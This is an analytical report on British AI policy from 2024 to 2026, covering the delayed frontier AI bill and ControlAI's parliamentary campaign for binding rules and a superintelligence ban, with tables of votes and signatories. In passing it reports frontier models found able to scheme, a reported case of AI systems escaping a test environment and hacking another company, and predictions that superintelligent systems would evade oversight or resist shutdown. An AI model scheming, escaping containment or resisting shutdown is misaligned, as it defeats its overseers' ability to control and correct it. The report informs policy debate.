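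When the bill returned to the Lords in May, Kidron proposed a shorter amendment that would have required ministers to make regulations obliging AI companies to tell copyright owners which of their works they had used. More than 400 artists, including Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa, signed an open letter in support.

The government lost five votes in the Lords on Kidron's copyright amendments.

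| Date in 2025 | For Kidron | Against | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 145 | 126 | 19 |
| 12 May | 272 | 125 | 147 |
| 19 May | 289 | 118 | 171 |
| 2 June | 242 | 116 | 126 |
| 4 June | 221 | 116 | 105 |

MPs overturned the first of the May defeats by 297 votes to 168. Their stated reason was that the amendment would cost public money, and by convention peers do not insist on the same text when MPs reject it on that ground. Kidron therefore reworded her proposal, and the bill kept moving between the Houses. Ministers said they also wanted transparency, but that it would be wrong to legislate on one part of the problem before they had worked through the more than 11,500 responses to the consultation.

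The government had already offered to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within 12 months of the bill becoming law. In further concessions, it shortened the deadline to nine months, added a progress statement after six, and promised to discuss the issue with parliamentarians and industry. The Lords gave way on 11 June, and the bill became law on 19 June without a transparency duty on AI companies.

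Kidron's amendments were about copyright and would not have required anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities. But they were the first proposals to win a vote in either House that would have put binding duties on frontier developers, including American ones. The size of the majorities showed that peers would defy the government repeatedly over AI, at least on behalf of a creative industry with famous supporters and an obvious grievance.

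### A broader bill, at least a year later

In early June, in the last days of the dispute over the data bill, the Guardian reported that Kyle now intended to introduce a comprehensive AI bill in the next parliamentary session. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, which summarises the report, says that the bill would cover safety and copyright and would be delayed by at least a year. It would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which sources expected in May 2026.

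Labour had planned a short bill on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to the Guardian, it would have required companies to hand over their models for AISI to test. Under the new plan, the bill would cover both that fairly narrow requirement and a dispute between the technology and creative industries that ministers had just failed to settle.

Questions about the AI bill soon turned to copyright. On 25 June Sir John Whittingdale, a Conservative former culture secretary, asked in the Commons when the government would introduce proposals on AI. Chris Bryant, the minister for data protection, replied that it would do so "as soon as we have legislative proposals", according to Westminster Brief. Whittingdale then asked for an assurance that the law would not impose a statutory licensing scheme on creative works and would leave licensing to the market.

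Ministers had still not published the consultation that Clark had promised "shortly" the previous October. In a written answer on 7 July 2025, she said it would come "later this year" (Parallel Parliament). On 18 July, an MP received her answer to a question about whether AISI would get statutory powers. She began with the economic benefits of AI, then said the government believed existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The Conservatives had taken the same approach, but Labour's manifesto had promised further regulation for the companies that build the models.

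Lord Holmes asked about the consultation in the Lords on 21 July. The minister replied that the government was preparing one to help the country get ready for "AI security risks", and would update Parliament in due course. Holmes said he had hoped to read it over the summer, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*.

### Liz Kendall takes over

Starmer reshuffled his government in September 2025. Kyle moved to the business department, and Liz Kendall replaced him as technology secretary. Kanishka Narayan took over from Clark as AI minister. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* pointed out that the government had produced neither a bill nor a consultation after more than a year in office.

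In February Kyle had said that the government would legislate, but the new ministers were more guarded about whether there would be a bill. On 17 November Holmes asked in the Lords when the government would publish the consultation and introduce a bill. Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered that the government did not speculate about legislation in future sessions and that she could not confirm the timing of "any such Bill". She promised to keep Parliament informed about "any consultations". Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) reproduces the exchange.

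Holmes said the Conservatives had largely waited to see, and "so it is with this Government". He cited a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, in which 72 per cent of people said specific regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Lloyd replied that regulators already dealt with AI in its various contexts and could respond to rapid change.

Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesman, asked about copyright the day before the first meeting of a parliamentary group set up after the data bill dispute. He argued that the group's discussions would be meaningless without a bill in 2026, and that failing to produce one would show the influence of the big technology companies. Lloyd said it would be "premature to decide the nature or timing of legislation" until the discussions had finished. *No UK AI bill timeline until copyright discussion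 complete, minister says* (Hersey, 2025) interprets this as applying to any overarching AI law. If so, the frontier safety rules that Labour had promised before the election now had to wait for an agreement between AI companies and rights holders.

Members calling for an AI bill also had different laws in mind. Holmes wanted one covering the whole economy. Lord Brennan of Canton, a Labour peer, wanted a commitment that developers would need creators' active consent. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, who had been a technology minister until September and had taken the data bill through the Lords, asked from the backbenches whether the government was testing its readiness for catastrophic misuse of AI and whether the results would inform legislation. Lloyd told her that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and that its research would "continue to inform our approach". Lord Ranger, a Conservative,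 was content with the existing arrangements and blamed the EU's AI Act for a fall in the number of new AI companies in Europe.

In a Commons debate on AI safety on 10 December, an MP asked for a timeline for a frontier AI bill and whether it would include "mandatory ex-ante evaluations for frontier AI models", tests that developers must carry out in advance (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Narayan replied, in part, that the government would act so that AI companies could make their own products safe. He gave the example of a new offence covering AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

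The government was by then legislating on particular harms of this kind. Kendall told Parliament on 3 December that it was examining how chatbots fitted within the Online Safety Act, which regulates social media and search companies, and what further measures it might need. In January 2026, an MP asked about the department's progress on an AI bill and the timetable. Narayan's answer, on Parallel Parliament, cited Kendall's statement and promised a ban on "nudification" apps, which generate fake nude images of real people. On the bill, he repeated that the government did not speculate about future sessions, and said it would "not hesitate to act" if evidence showed a need. Unlike Clark's answer a year earlier, his did not mention the manifesto commitment.

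### The King's Speech of May 2026

Kyle had planned to introduce the comprehensive bill in the next session. The King opened that session on 13 May 2026 with a speech that does not mention artificial intelligence (UK government, *The King's Speech 2026*, 2026). The government's background notes list 37 bills, including drafts, and none is an AI bill (Prime Minister's Office, *The King's Speech 2026*, 2026). IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* called an AI bill "conspicuously absent".

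AI does appear in the notes on other bills. The Regulating for Growth Bill would let ministers relax or suspend existing laws for supervised trials of new products, possibly including AI products that span several sectors. If a trial succeeded, the government could quickly make the change permanent. The bill would also strengthen regulators' duty to consider economic growth. The government said that the bill was "not about deregulation" and that trials would protect consumers, workers and human rights. One reason it gave for the bill was that almost a third of the leaders of British AI start-ups were considering moving abroad because of complex regulation and a shortage of capital.

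*UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth, stays quiet on broader regulation* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that industry groups welcomed these sandbox powers but said that businesses still lacked clarity about AI rules. Other critics worried about safeguards and a loss of parliamentary scrutiny. Lord Holmes's bill also included a regulatory sandbox, but alongside new duties on companies.

The notes discuss frontier AI in the section on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government had carried over from the previous session. They warn that new models are increasingly able to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and give the example of Mythos, which the American company Anthropic had announced in April. AISI had found Mythos substantially better at cyber attacks than any model it had assessed before. The bill would make likely targets more secure. Among other measures,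 it would bring data centres under the cyber security rules and give organisations 24 hours to report a serious incident. The notes propose no duty on the companies that develop such models.

MPs raised the omission a week later. At Commons questions, a Labour MP said that even Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, now wanted mandatory vetting of AI models before release, and asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. Narayan cited existing law and "ongoing conversations on further policy". Another MP asked whether the government would change the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in response to models that can find software vulnerabilities. Westminster Brief records both questions. Narayan also told MPs that day that ministers had taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content, according to Parallel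 Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026).

In the Lords on 4 June, a peer pressed for a general AI law covering AI officers in businesses, labelling and public engagement, all of which were in Lord Holmes's bill (Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*). Starmer left office the following month without introducing the frontier bill. Burnham took over without an election, so his government's mandate still rested on the manifesto that had promised the frontier bill.

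## The ControlAI campaign

While ministers postponed the frontier bill, ControlAI, a small campaign group, was asking MPs and peers individually to sign a statement reminding the government that it had promised binding rules. The group wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which it believes could wipe out humanity. By May 2026 it had 125 signatures from members of the UK Parliament and of the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The statement does not mention a prohibition, so a signature does not show that a member supports ControlAI's main aim.

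### The organisation and its funding

Andrea Miotti is the founder and chief executive of ControlAI, according to the group. It grew out of the AI company Conjecture in 2023 and is based in London, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. In a summary of ControlAI's results, Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), wrote that it had fewer than 15 staff.

It is unclear who pays for the campaign. Longterm Wiki says that ControlAI has disclosed no major funders and was trying to raise £1 million around the end of 2025. It lists the group as a 501(c)(4), a type of American non-profit that can lobby without publishing its donors' names. Miotti has accused AI companies of lobbying governments to stall regulation, so it would be fair to ask him who funds ControlAI's own lobbying.

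Miotti argues that countries will make the sacrifices needed to stop superintelligence only if their politicians understand the danger, so ControlAI tries to brief as many of them as it can. Informed countries could then ban superintelligence at home and negotiate a treaty, with inspections and sanctions like those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. He calls the UK the "proof of concept" for similar work in the United States, Canada and Germany.

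### How the briefings worked

ControlAI held its first briefings in September 2024 and began approaching parliamentarians systematically that November. It had no contacts in Parliament, so its staff wrote to members without an introduction and kept writing if they got no answer. Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser, gave most of the early briefings. She estimates in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80 to 85 per cent of the members she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. MPs typically had three to five staff, who rarely had time to study the subject.

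A briefing took about 45 minutes. García Martínez liked to start with a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She showed members the list of signatories, reasoning that a campaigner who made the claim alone would have to prove it. She then explained that developers train AI systems on data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and so do not fully understand how the systems work. She also cited Apollo Research experiments that found frontier models could scheme, or covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend.

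She argued for regulation by comparing AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers must show a bridge can bear its load before the public uses it, and drug companies must test a medicine before they sell it. In a YouGov poll run with ControlAI, 87 per cent of people in Britain wanted AI developers to prove their systems were safe before releasing them.

At the end of the meeting she asked the member to sign the statement and suggest a colleague to approach. About one in three of those asked had signed by mid-May 2025, and the rate later rose to about one in two. These members had agreed to spend 45 minutes on the subject, so they were probably easier to persuade than the average MP.

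In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find because early signatories felt they were taking a risk. After 40 or 50 names, supporters began introducing ControlAI to colleagues, and members found it easier to sign when they saw people they trusted on its public list. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample, peers 35 per cent and members of the devolved legislatures 22 per cent.

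ControlAI also gave the public a tool for emailing their representatives. The group's British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026, according to an assessment of the campaign by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The two writers estimate that the emails directly produced only five to ten signatures.

### What a signatory affirms

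ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* consists of four sentences in three short paragraphs.

The first paragraph reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company bosses have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It accurately describes the 2023 statement, so a member who thought those experts were mistaken could sign it without contradiction. But few politicians would sign it if they thought the fear was absurd. MPs and staffers had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". ControlAI says its supporters acknowledge the extinction threat, which goes slightly further than the text they signed.

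In the second paragraph, the signatories praise specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, and then state, "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." This is their own prediction, and a firm one, because they use "would" rather than "could". They do not define superintelligence or say how likely it is or when it might arrive. They also do not mention the general-purpose models that companies sell now, which are neither specialised nor superintelligent and which any frontier AI law would have to deal with first.

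According to the last paragraph, the UK can get the benefits and limit the risks by "delivering on its promise" of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Labour members could easily sign the statement because this promise was in their own manifesto, while Conservatives could sign it and point out that Labour had broken the promise. Viscount Camrose, who had opposed Holmes's bill as a minister, is among the signatories.

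The statement does not specify which systems count as the most powerful, what their developers would have to do, or who would enforce the rules. Members could sign it whether they only wanted to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements compulsory or wanted to shut down the most advanced research. García Martínez writes that the statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition, and that ControlAI moved on to arguing for a prohibition as members came to understand the issue.

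### More than 100 names

If one in three of the roughly 70 parliamentarians briefed by mid-May 2025 became supporters, the campaign would have had about 25. ControlAI (2025) announced more than 85 supporters on 6 November, and Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative former environment minister, became the 90th within a week. The total passed 100 in the second week of December. Friedman (2025) reported in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* that ControlAI called this the world's first coalition of lawmakers to recognise the threat from AI. lgonza and a co-author searched the major English-speaking legislatures and the EU's for an earlier one and found none, but they admit their search was not exhaustive.

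Supporters used the announcement to ask for different things. *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation*, a news item from the Christian charity CARE, quotes several of them. Goldsmith wanted an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence until people know how to contain it. Lord Browne, a Labour former defence secretary, said superintelligence would be the most perilous technological development since nuclear weapons. The Bishop of Oxford called for a watchdog to oversee the public sector's use of AI and for minimum testing standards for AI companies. He was also worried about mental health and the environment.

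A DSIT spokesperson replied that existing rules already covered AI. The government had been clear that British law must be ready for the technology, the spokesperson said, and "that position has not changed". The reply did not mention the manifesto promise. A week earlier, according to the House of Lords Library, Liz Kendall had told a Commons committee that she was thinking about specific areas for action "rather than a big all-encompassing bill". The statement had called for rules on the most powerful systems, as Labour had promised, not for an all-encompassing bill. Kendall did not commit to such rules.

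By 5 May 2026 the list had 125 names, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments two days later, so some of the 32 devolved members may no longer hold seats. Fortune (2026) still gave the total as more than 125 on 30 July. ControlAI added about 15 names in the five weeks before the December announcement and about 25 in the five months after it. The published totals therefore do not support García Martínez's statement in February that the message was spreading "faster and faster".

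### The draft bill

According to the page that carries its statement, ControlAI had meanwhile prepared a full draft bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers, presented it to the prime minister's office, and was looking for a member to introduce it. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* names Daniel Greenberg as one of the lawyers. ControlAI later published a draft, which may differ from the version it gave the prime minister's office.

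ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state. An AI system qualifies if it can seriously damage national security because it is able to disable, evade or displace the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft has four main parts for developers and their suppliers:

- Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence would be a crime, and so would recklessly risking its development. Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.
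- Developers would have to take precautions against improving their systems' ability to do any of four things without meaningful human direction: hack, manipulate people into causing harm, acquire money, or develop dangerous technology such as weapons.
- It would be a crime to pursue AI systems that could do much of the work of AI research with little human direction.
- Designated suppliers of computing power would have to record who their customers were, how much they used and, where known, what for.

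The home secretary could send inspectors to test a system, suspend a developer's work, or issue an emergency direction lasting up to six months, even to a developer that had followed every rule.

The bill that ControlAI calls "surgical" would leave most businesses that use AI alone, but it would restrict much more of frontier developers' work than a ban limited to superintelligence, which remains hypothetical. If a London laboratory trained a model to break into computer networks so that their owners could fix the weaknesses, its directors could face life imprisonment, even if the model fell well short of superintelligence. Under the draft, work designed to improve an AI system's independent hacking counts as work towards superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence.

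The draft does not include the Bishop of Oxford's watchdog. It would give the powers to the home secretary, who could delegate enforcement to a public authority. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, wrote in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that he wanted AISI to help enforce a ban. The draft also does not require every frontier model to pass a minimum set of tests before release, although inspectors could demand access to a model.

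Work done wholly abroad would not be an offence, so the ban would not stop an American company from building superintelligence in the United States. The draft would therefore require the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban and to convene ministers from other countries at least twice a year. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, argues that Britain should ban superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition of states to do the same. A British ban would offer little protection if the other states refused.

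Sobel introduced a bill drawn up by ControlAI in September 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported.

### How the campaign compares with others

The Effective Altruism Forum post compares ControlAI's sign-up rate with those of eight other British campaigns, all well known and chosen for variety. Its two writers disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They also disclose that ControlAI supplied some of the data and had a chance to comment on the draft.

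They gathered information on how many people each campaign signed up, how long it took, how many staff it had, and what advantages it started with. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge was for local councillors and Greenpeace's was for voters, while the other six campaigns targeted national lawmakers. The table gives the closest comparisons, with yearly rates calculated from the post's totals.

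| Campaign | Demand | Lawmakers signed | Duration | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | A climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 |
| The Big Ask (2005) | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

The post concludes that ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest in recent British politics and, with roughly three parliamentary staff, one of the most efficient. It had no famous early backers or friends in Parliament, and its subject was unfamiliar. By contrast, Labour insiders ran the People's Pledge, and Boris Johnson signed it within ten days. The writers recommend giving ControlAI more money.

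The comparison overstates ControlAI's relative success. ControlAI's total includes the 32 devolved politicians, while the People's Pledge counted only MPs. ControlAI's Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the two Houses, so it had signed up about 46 MPs, or 35 a year. That is well below the People's Pledge and about the same as Zero Hour, which signed up over 192 MPs in five and a half years. The 16 months are also counted from December 2024, and counting from the first briefings in September would reduce ControlAI's overall rate from 94 a year to about 75. Even so, it is a good result for three people who started with no contacts.

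Nobody had replied to the post by 9 June 2026, but the writers themselves raise the main objection, that signatures are not policy. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign got a climate bill into the Queen's Speech 18 months after the campaign began, and the bill became law. ControlAI's campaign was about the same age when the King's Speech of May 2026 left out AI legislation. The writers also concede that they cannot tell how many members would have reached similar views without a briefing.

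Their figures on lobbying may partly explain why the names had so little effect on ministers. Government records for October 2024 to December 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, 314 of them at DSIT. ControlAI had about one meeting across government and none at DSIT. Google alone met DSIT ministers about AI 37 times, compared with 28 meetings for all non-industry groups combined. As the writers note, meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and ControlAI had chosen to focus on backbenchers.

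### What supporters did in Parliament

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, also organised parliamentarians. In August 2025 it published a letter in which 60 of them accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without timely safety information. According to Westminster Brief, PauseAI helped Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, prepare for a debate on AI safety on 10 December. Mohamed was not on ControlAI's list the following May.

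The debate took place in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, where MPs cannot vote on the subject. Mohamed defined AI safety as the possibility of AI systems directly harming or killing people, for example through autonomous weapons or cyber attacks. At least two of ControlAI's supporters spoke, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and Neil Duncan-Jordan of Labour, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) and its companion page. García Martínez says that MPs used debates and articles that month to call for a ban on superintelligence.

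Two debates in the Lords followed in January 2026. Lord Fairfax, the Conservative who had talked most about frontier AI when peers debated Lord Holmes's bill, opened the first on 8 January by asking how the government would keep advanced AI controllable. He quoted a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. Fairfax called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), and feared that there might be only about five years to act. The head of MI5 had been more cautious in the speech Fairfax quoted, saying that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" but that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm.

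On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans ministers had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. He began by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His question went well beyond the statement he had signed, and a minister had to respond to the idea of stopping development altogether.

Peers also asked about superintelligence at question time. On 26 January a minister said that people still disagreed about its definition and "whether it is achievable", according to Westminster Brief. On 3 February the government answered that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security. Westminster Brief records that the peer who had asked then thanked the minister for indicating that superintelligence "is expected to emerge" within a couple of years,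 although the minister had not said that. In both answers, the government relied on AISI's voluntary testing to spot the risks.

In March Sobel tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says that the group worked on it with him and that more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. By summer he was planning a separate bill to ban superintelligence. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he pointed to OpenAI's recent admission that its systems had escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. He also cited the 125 parliamentarians in ControlAI's coalition, although they had signed a call for regulation, not a ban.

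### Is the campaign right about the risk?

Some of the people ControlAI briefed doubted that AI was powerful enough to worry about. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Others suspected that AI companies exaggerated the danger to attract investors. García Martínez answered that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to warn about AI, and that some company employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak publicly. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, though the people giving them could still be wrong.

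The House of Lords Library's briefing for the January debate reported that experts did not think AI systems could yet undermine human control, and that they disagreed about when, if ever, this would become a significant risk. ControlAI expresses much less doubt. It tells visitors to its website that a superintelligent system could arrive before 2030 and that no method exists to control one. OpenAI's incident with Hugging Face made an escape from human control easier to imagine, but it did not settle whether superintelligence is close or whether developers could learn to control it.

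García Martínez's comparison with bridges and medicines is a stronger argument for regulation, because it does not depend on a forecast. If a product might be very dangerous, it is reasonable to make the manufacturer show that it is safe. But the comparison supports compulsory testing before release better than it supports life imprisonment for research.

Another objection, similar to Baroness Stowell's in the debate on Holmes's bill, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. García Martínez argues instead that the harms of social media show why politicians should plan for a technology's dangers before they appear. She also found that sexualised deepfakes had made some parliamentarians more willing to ask whether the law could cope with AI. There is little sign that the campaign diverted ministers from present harms. During its first 18 months, they legislated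 on deepfakes and took powers over chatbots, but placed no new duties on the developers of frontier models to address catastrophic risk.

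## Who signed, by party and House

On 16 May 2026, ControlAI's published list of supporters had 120 distinct names: 44 MPs, 44 peers, 16 members of the Scottish Parliament, nine of the Senedd (the Welsh parliament) and seven of the Northern Ireland Assembly. For 5 May, lgonza and a co-author also reported 32 supporters in the devolved legislatures, but they reported 93 at Westminster, compared with 88 on the list.

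The "more than 100" supporters of December 2025 were therefore not all MPs and peers. CARE made clear at the time that the total included politicians from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but some reports were less precise. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* referred to over 100 "UK parliamentarians" and mentioned only MPs in its headline.

The actual number of Westminster supporters that month was probably about 70, because 30 of the first 100 names on the list belong to devolved politicians. The list seems to be roughly in order of signing, since Lord Goldsmith, whom ControlAI announced as its 90th supporter, is 91st.

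Mixing the legislatures also inflates the campaign's reach. lgonza and the co-author say ControlAI has signed up about 8.9 per cent of parliamentarians. They appear to have divided all 125 supporters by the number of MPs and peers alone. The 93 Westminster supporters are 6.4 per cent of the 1,446 members of the two Houses (650 MPs and, in late November 2026, 796 peers).

### The Commons

The table adds each supporter's party, which ControlAI's list omits, and shows each party's supporters as a share of the seats it won in July 2024. By-elections and defections have since changed some seat totals.

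| Party | Supporters ÷ seats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 ÷ 411 | 6.1% |
| Scottish National Party (SNP) | 5 ÷ 9 | 55.6% |
| Green | 4 ÷ 4 | 100% |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 ÷ 4 | 100% |
| Conservative | 3 ÷ 121 | 2.5% |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 ÷ 72 | 1.4% |
| SDLP (Northern Ireland) | 1 ÷ 2 | 50% |
| Alliance (Northern Ireland) | 1 ÷ 1 | 100% |
| Whole House | 44 ÷ 650 | 6.8% |

Relative to seats won, the campaign has drawn far more support from small parties than from large ones. The five smaller parties in the table won 20 seats and supplied 15 supporters. Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats won 604 seats and supplied 29 supporters, equal to 4.8 per cent of their seats. In a group of four MPs, one convinced member can easily talk to the other three, and none of them expects to become a minister soon.

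Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesman in the Lords, is a supporter and has asked for more AI regulation than almost anyone else in Parliament. Oddly, only one of his party's 72 MPs, Wera Hobhouse, had joined him.

More than half of the MPs who signed were Labour, but they were far too few to defeat the government. Based on the 2024 election results, that would take roughly 90 Labour MPs voting with every opposition member.

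### The Lords

Eight of the 44 peers on the list were hereditary peers, who lost the right to sit at the end of April 2026. According to the House of Lords Library, the government gave life peerages to four of them, Viscount Camrose, Earl Howe, Viscount Colville and Lord Ravensdale, so they could return. Lord Bethell, Lord Inglewood, Lord Strathcarron and Lord Fairfax, who had opened the January debate on controlling advanced AI, did not get one. Lord Browne has also said he is retiring, which leaves the campaign with at most 39 of the 44 peers.

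The shares below divide the remaining supporters by each group's membership in late November 2026.

| Group | On the list | Remaining ÷ members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 16 | 14 ÷ 246 | 5.7% |
| Crossbench | 10 | 9 ÷ 154 | 5.8% |
| Labour | 9 | 8 ÷ 232 | 3.4% |
| Liberal Democrat | 3 | 3 ÷ 79 | 3.8% |
| Non-affiliated | 3 | 2 ÷ 45 | 4.4% |
| Bishops | 2 | 2 ÷ 25 | 8.0% |
| Plaid Cymru | 1 | 1 ÷ 2 | 50% |
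| Whole House | 44 | 39 ÷ 796 | 4.9% |

Half of the Westminster signatories were peers, but MPs were slightly more likely to sign. The signatories in the two Houses differed mainly by party. Of the 19 Conservatives, 16 were peers, while 25 of the 34 Labour supporters were MPs. The campaign could call itself cross-party in both Houses, but very few of its Conservative supporters would have to defend their position to voters.

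### The devolved legislatures

These members cannot vote on bills at Westminster. The seat totals are from the 2021 elections in Scotland and Wales and the 2022 election in Northern Ireland.

| Legislature | Party | Supporters ÷ seats | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Parliament | SNP | 9 ÷ 64 | 14% |
| | Scottish Greens | 4 ÷ 8 | 50% |
| | Labour | 1 ÷ 22 | 5% |
| | Conservative | 1 ÷ 31 | 3% |
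| | Liberal Democrat | 1 ÷ 4 | 25% |
| Senedd | Labour | 5 ÷ 30 | 17% |
| | Plaid Cymru | 3 ÷ 13 | 23% |
| | Conservative | 1 ÷ 16 | 6% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | Alliance | 3 ÷ 17 | 18% |
| | SDLP | 3 ÷ 8 | 38% |
| | People Before Profit | 1 ÷ 1 | 100% |

The elections of 7 May had already put the Scottish and Welsh entries out of date. In Wales, 67 of the 96 members of the new Senedd had not sat in the old one.

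### The September letter

In a letter of 11 September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, a much stronger demand than the statement's. If between 71 and 79 people signed, they made up about 5 per cent of the two Houses. Because all of them were MPs or peers, the letter should be compared with the 93 MPs and peers who signed the statement, not with all 125 of its signatories.

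Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reports that they included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians and 15 former ministers. The article names five people who signed:

| Signatory | House and group | On the statement list? |
|---|---|---|
| John McDonnell | Commons, Labour | Yes |
| Lord Goldsmith | Lords, Conservative | Yes |
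| Lord Butler | Lords, crossbench | Yes |
| Baroness Foster | Lords, non-affiliated | Yes |
| Baroness Benjamin | Lords, Liberal Democrat | No |

Four out of five suggests a large overlap, but journalists name the best-known signatories, so these five may not be typical. The overlap cannot have been complete in either direction, because Benjamin had not signed the statement by May and, if the letter had fewer than 80 names, at least 14 of the statement's 93 Westminster supporters did not sign the letter. Some of those supporters had left Parliament, and others may have wanted regulation but not a ban.

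### Who is missing

No UK government minister was on the list in May 2026. Ministers have to support government policy in public or resign, so they could hardly sign a call for the government to keep its promise. The list did include Naomi Long, Northern Ireland's justice minister and leader of the Alliance Party.

Burnham has not signed, and neither have the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch, the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey or Reform UK's Nigel Farage. No MP from Reform, the Democratic Unionist Party or Sinn Féin has signed. Some leaders of smaller parties have, including Claire Hanna of the SDLP and Liz Saville Roberts, who leads Plaid Cymru's MPs. Adrian Ramsay and Carla Denyer, who led the Greens together until 2025, also signed.

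Absence from the list does not always mean disagreement. Speaking to the committee that questions prime ministers on 30 November 2026, Burnham said that countries must urgently unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Most of the campaign's supporters would agree with that statement, although it does not commit the government to a law.

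Some opposition frontbenchers also signed. Camrose was the Conservatives' shadow science and technology minister in the Lords from September 2024 to July 2026, so he spoke for his party on AI while supporting the campaign. Howe was deputy leader of the Conservative peers.

### Former ministers and the security argument

At least 18 of the 44 peers had served as UK ministers or government whips, compared with at least five of the 44 MPs. ControlAI's statement page most prominently features Camrose, Baroness Kidron, Lord Browne, Sir John Whittingdale, Anneliese Dodds and Ben Lake. All except Kidron and Lake are former ministers. The six include one Labour MP and one Conservative MP, which makes support in the Commons look much more evenly split between those parties than it is.

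Browne has explained his reasons most fully. He was defence secretary from 2006 to 2008 and later worked on nuclear disarmament. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he recalls that some scientists on the American atomic bomb project feared the first test would set fire to the atmosphere, and that they went ahead after calculating that this was extremely unlikely. Browne argues that today's AI scientists have made no such reassuring calculation and say they know of no way to control a system more intelligent than people. He adds that a nuclear weapon cannot copy itself or resist being switched off.

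The comparison is useful because the physicists understood the reaction well enough to rule out a disaster, and nobody can yet do this for superintelligence. But this does not show that disaster is likely, and Browne's claim that a superintelligent system would resist shutdown is a prediction.

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a minister under Tony Blair, Gordon Brown and Keir Starmer, looks to arms control as a precedent. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he cites Britain's part in negotiating the treaties on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons, landmines and the arms trade. He thinks targeted rules for the most powerful models would leave useful applications free to grow. The landmine treaty is one of his less encouraging examples, because the United States and China, home to nearly all frontier developers, never joined it.

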